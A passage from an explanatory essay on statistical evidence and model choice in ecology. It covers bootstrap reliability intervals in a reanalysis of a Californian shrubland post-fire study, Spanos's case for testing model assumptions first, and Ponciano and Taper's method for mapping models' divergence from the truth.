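Taper and colleagues applied both intervals to a well-known 2006 study of Californian shrubland by James Grace and Jon Keeley, who analysed surveys of 90 sites over the five years after wildfires. Grace and Keeley used a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions in which each link, or path, represents one variable's direct effect on another. In their best model, for example, older stands of shrubs burn more severely, and severe burning reduces later plant cover. Plant cover, local growing conditions, variation within the site and position in the landscape all directly affect the number of species.

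The reanalysis compared this model with nine others that each lacked one of its paths, using 4,000 resamples and 90% intervals:

- For three paths, the evidence was strong and secure by the global interval, and very secure by the local one. A new study in the same environment would almost always support them.
- For two more, including the effect of within-site variation on the number of species, the evidence was strong but secure only by the local interval. A team repeating the study should collect a larger sample.
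- For the effect of plant cover on the number of species, the evidence was strong but insecure by both intervals, and the global interval included zero.
- For the last three paths, the evidence was barely prognostic or weak. These included the direct effects of growing conditions and landscape position on the number of species.

Five further comparisons tested whether to add one or two paths to the model. The evidence was slightly against adding them, but weak every time. Taper and colleagues agree that Grace and Keeley chose the best of the models considered, but object to interpreting only that model, because several others remain plausible. They compare this to reporting an estimate without its uncertainty.

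They also note that strong and secure evidence that a path is *absent* would require more than 1,000 sites. This figure follows from the Schwarz penalty, which limits the evidence against one extra parameter to log n, and log n reaches 7 at 1,097 observations. Secure evidence may take far more observations. In the example with a normal mean and a 90% global interval, it would take about 2,500 if the estimate were exactly zero and about 60,000 if it were one standard error from zero.

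Even the global interval describes an ideal repetition of the study, with new sites that vary just as the original 90 did. Real repetitions take place in other years and places, so Taper and colleagues think several modest studies spread over space and time would give a more realistic picture of the uncertainty than one large study.

### Testing the assumptions first

A secure result may still favour the better of two useless models, so Spanos (2023) wants investigators to test a model's assumptions before using its likelihood for anything. *Statistical Model Validation* gives the example of a regression that leaves out a trend over time. The true slope is 0.5, but in 10,000 simulated samples of 100 observations, the estimated slope averaged 1.99, and a 5% test rejected the true value every time. The model still appeared to explain 99.5% of the variation in the outcome.

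Resampling would not reveal this error, because the bootstrap measures how much chance affects the comparison and the error is not due to chance. Every resample includes the effect of the trend, so the refitted slope stays near 2. Both intervals would still indicate secure evidence for a slope of 2 over a slope of 0.5.

Resampling single observations also assumes that they are independent. If a coin gives 50 heads and then 50 tails, drawing tosses at random destroys the order that shows something is wrong. Spanos gives a less obvious example with two samples of 100 measurements. Their means (32.1 and 32.8) and standard deviations are similar, and the usual tests give almost the same results for both. But the first contains 50 runs, close to the 51 expected from independent data, while the second contains only 32. The second sample therefore carries less information about the mean than its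 likelihood implies. An investigator who counted the runs would know to choose a model that allows for dependence, or at least to resample blocks of neighbouring measurements.

Spanos notes that a model can pass such tests and still be wrong, because a test may have too little power or check for the wrong kind of error. Failing a test also does not show which alternative is right. The second sample might come from a process in which each value depends on the last, or from one whose mean drifts.

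A test also cannot show whether a model's error matters for the question at hand. The Poisson model of hospital falls would fail a test of its variance, but its adjusted likelihood ratio is still usable. In a small sample, a test might not detect an error that matters a great deal. Investigators should still run the tests, but comparing only models that pass would exclude some useful comparisons.

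### Estimating the distance to the truth

Spanos's tests examine particular assumptions, but one can also estimate how far each model is from the truth overall. In *Comparative Evidence-Based Model Choice*, Bandyopadhyay, Shetty and Brittan (2025) propose that the value of choosing a model should rise with the evidence for it and fall with its distance from the truth. They also require the reliability of evidence to be measurable, and the bootstrap intervals provide that measure. In their example of a household's gas use at different outdoor temperatures, criteria designed for prediction and for explanation choose the same model, but this agreement cannot show that the model is close to the truth.

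Comparing two models gives only the difference between their divergences. Ponciano and Taper (2019), in *Model Projections in Model Space*, try to recover the divergences themselves. Each divergence is the average logarithm of the true probabilities minus the average logarithm of the model's probabilities. In the earlier example, where the true success probability is 0.65, the first average is −0.647. The second is −0.672 for the model with 0.75, so that model's divergence is 0.025.

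Dividing a model's AIC by −2n gives an estimate of its average. The average for the truth is harder to estimate because g is unknown. Ponciano and Taper estimate it from the distances between neighbouring observations, since observations are closer together where the true density is high. This method requires independent data.

They then draw a map of the models. They calculate the divergence between every pair of fitted models and place the models on a plane so that the squared distances between them match these divergences as closely as possible. The truth may lie above the plane, at a height h over some point m. By Pythagoras' theorem, each model fi should satisfy

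K(g, fi) = (distance from fi to m)² + h².

A computer searches for the position of m that makes h as nearly equal as possible for all the models. A large h would mean that the truth has a feature that none of the candidates can represent. If h is small but m is far from every candidate, a new model between the existing ones might do better.

Ponciano and Taper tested the method on simulated counts of the male horseshoe crabs that gather around nesting pairs. They generated the counts with a detailed simulation of the crabs' behaviour, so they knew the true process, and fitted nine standard distributions to them. The estimated position of m was 0.38 from the correct one. A weighted average of the models, which many ecologists would use instead, was 1.78 away. In a second test, with 41 models fitted to data simulated from the plant study, the estimate of m was again closer than the average.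 The estimate also stayed fairly stable when they removed models from one side of the map, while the average moved.

The map can still rank the models incorrectly. In the crab example, a negative binomial distribution with extra zeros was closest to the truth according to the true divergences, but a Poisson distribution with extra zeros was closer on the map, even when Ponciano and Taper drew the map from the true values. Investigators should therefore rank the models by their divergences and use the map to see how the models relate to each other.

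Neither test shows how well the method detects a truth far from the plane, because the correct value of h was almost zero both times. For the plant data it was 0.00000006 and the estimate was 0.0002, an error of no practical importance. But a method meant to warn investigators about inadequate models also needs tests in which h is large. Ponciano and Taper had not yet developed confidence limits for their estimates, so an investigator who finds a moderate h can't tell whether it reflects a real distance between the truth and the plane or sampling error. A large h also doesn't show which assumption has failed, and finding that out still requires tests of the kind Spanos recommends.
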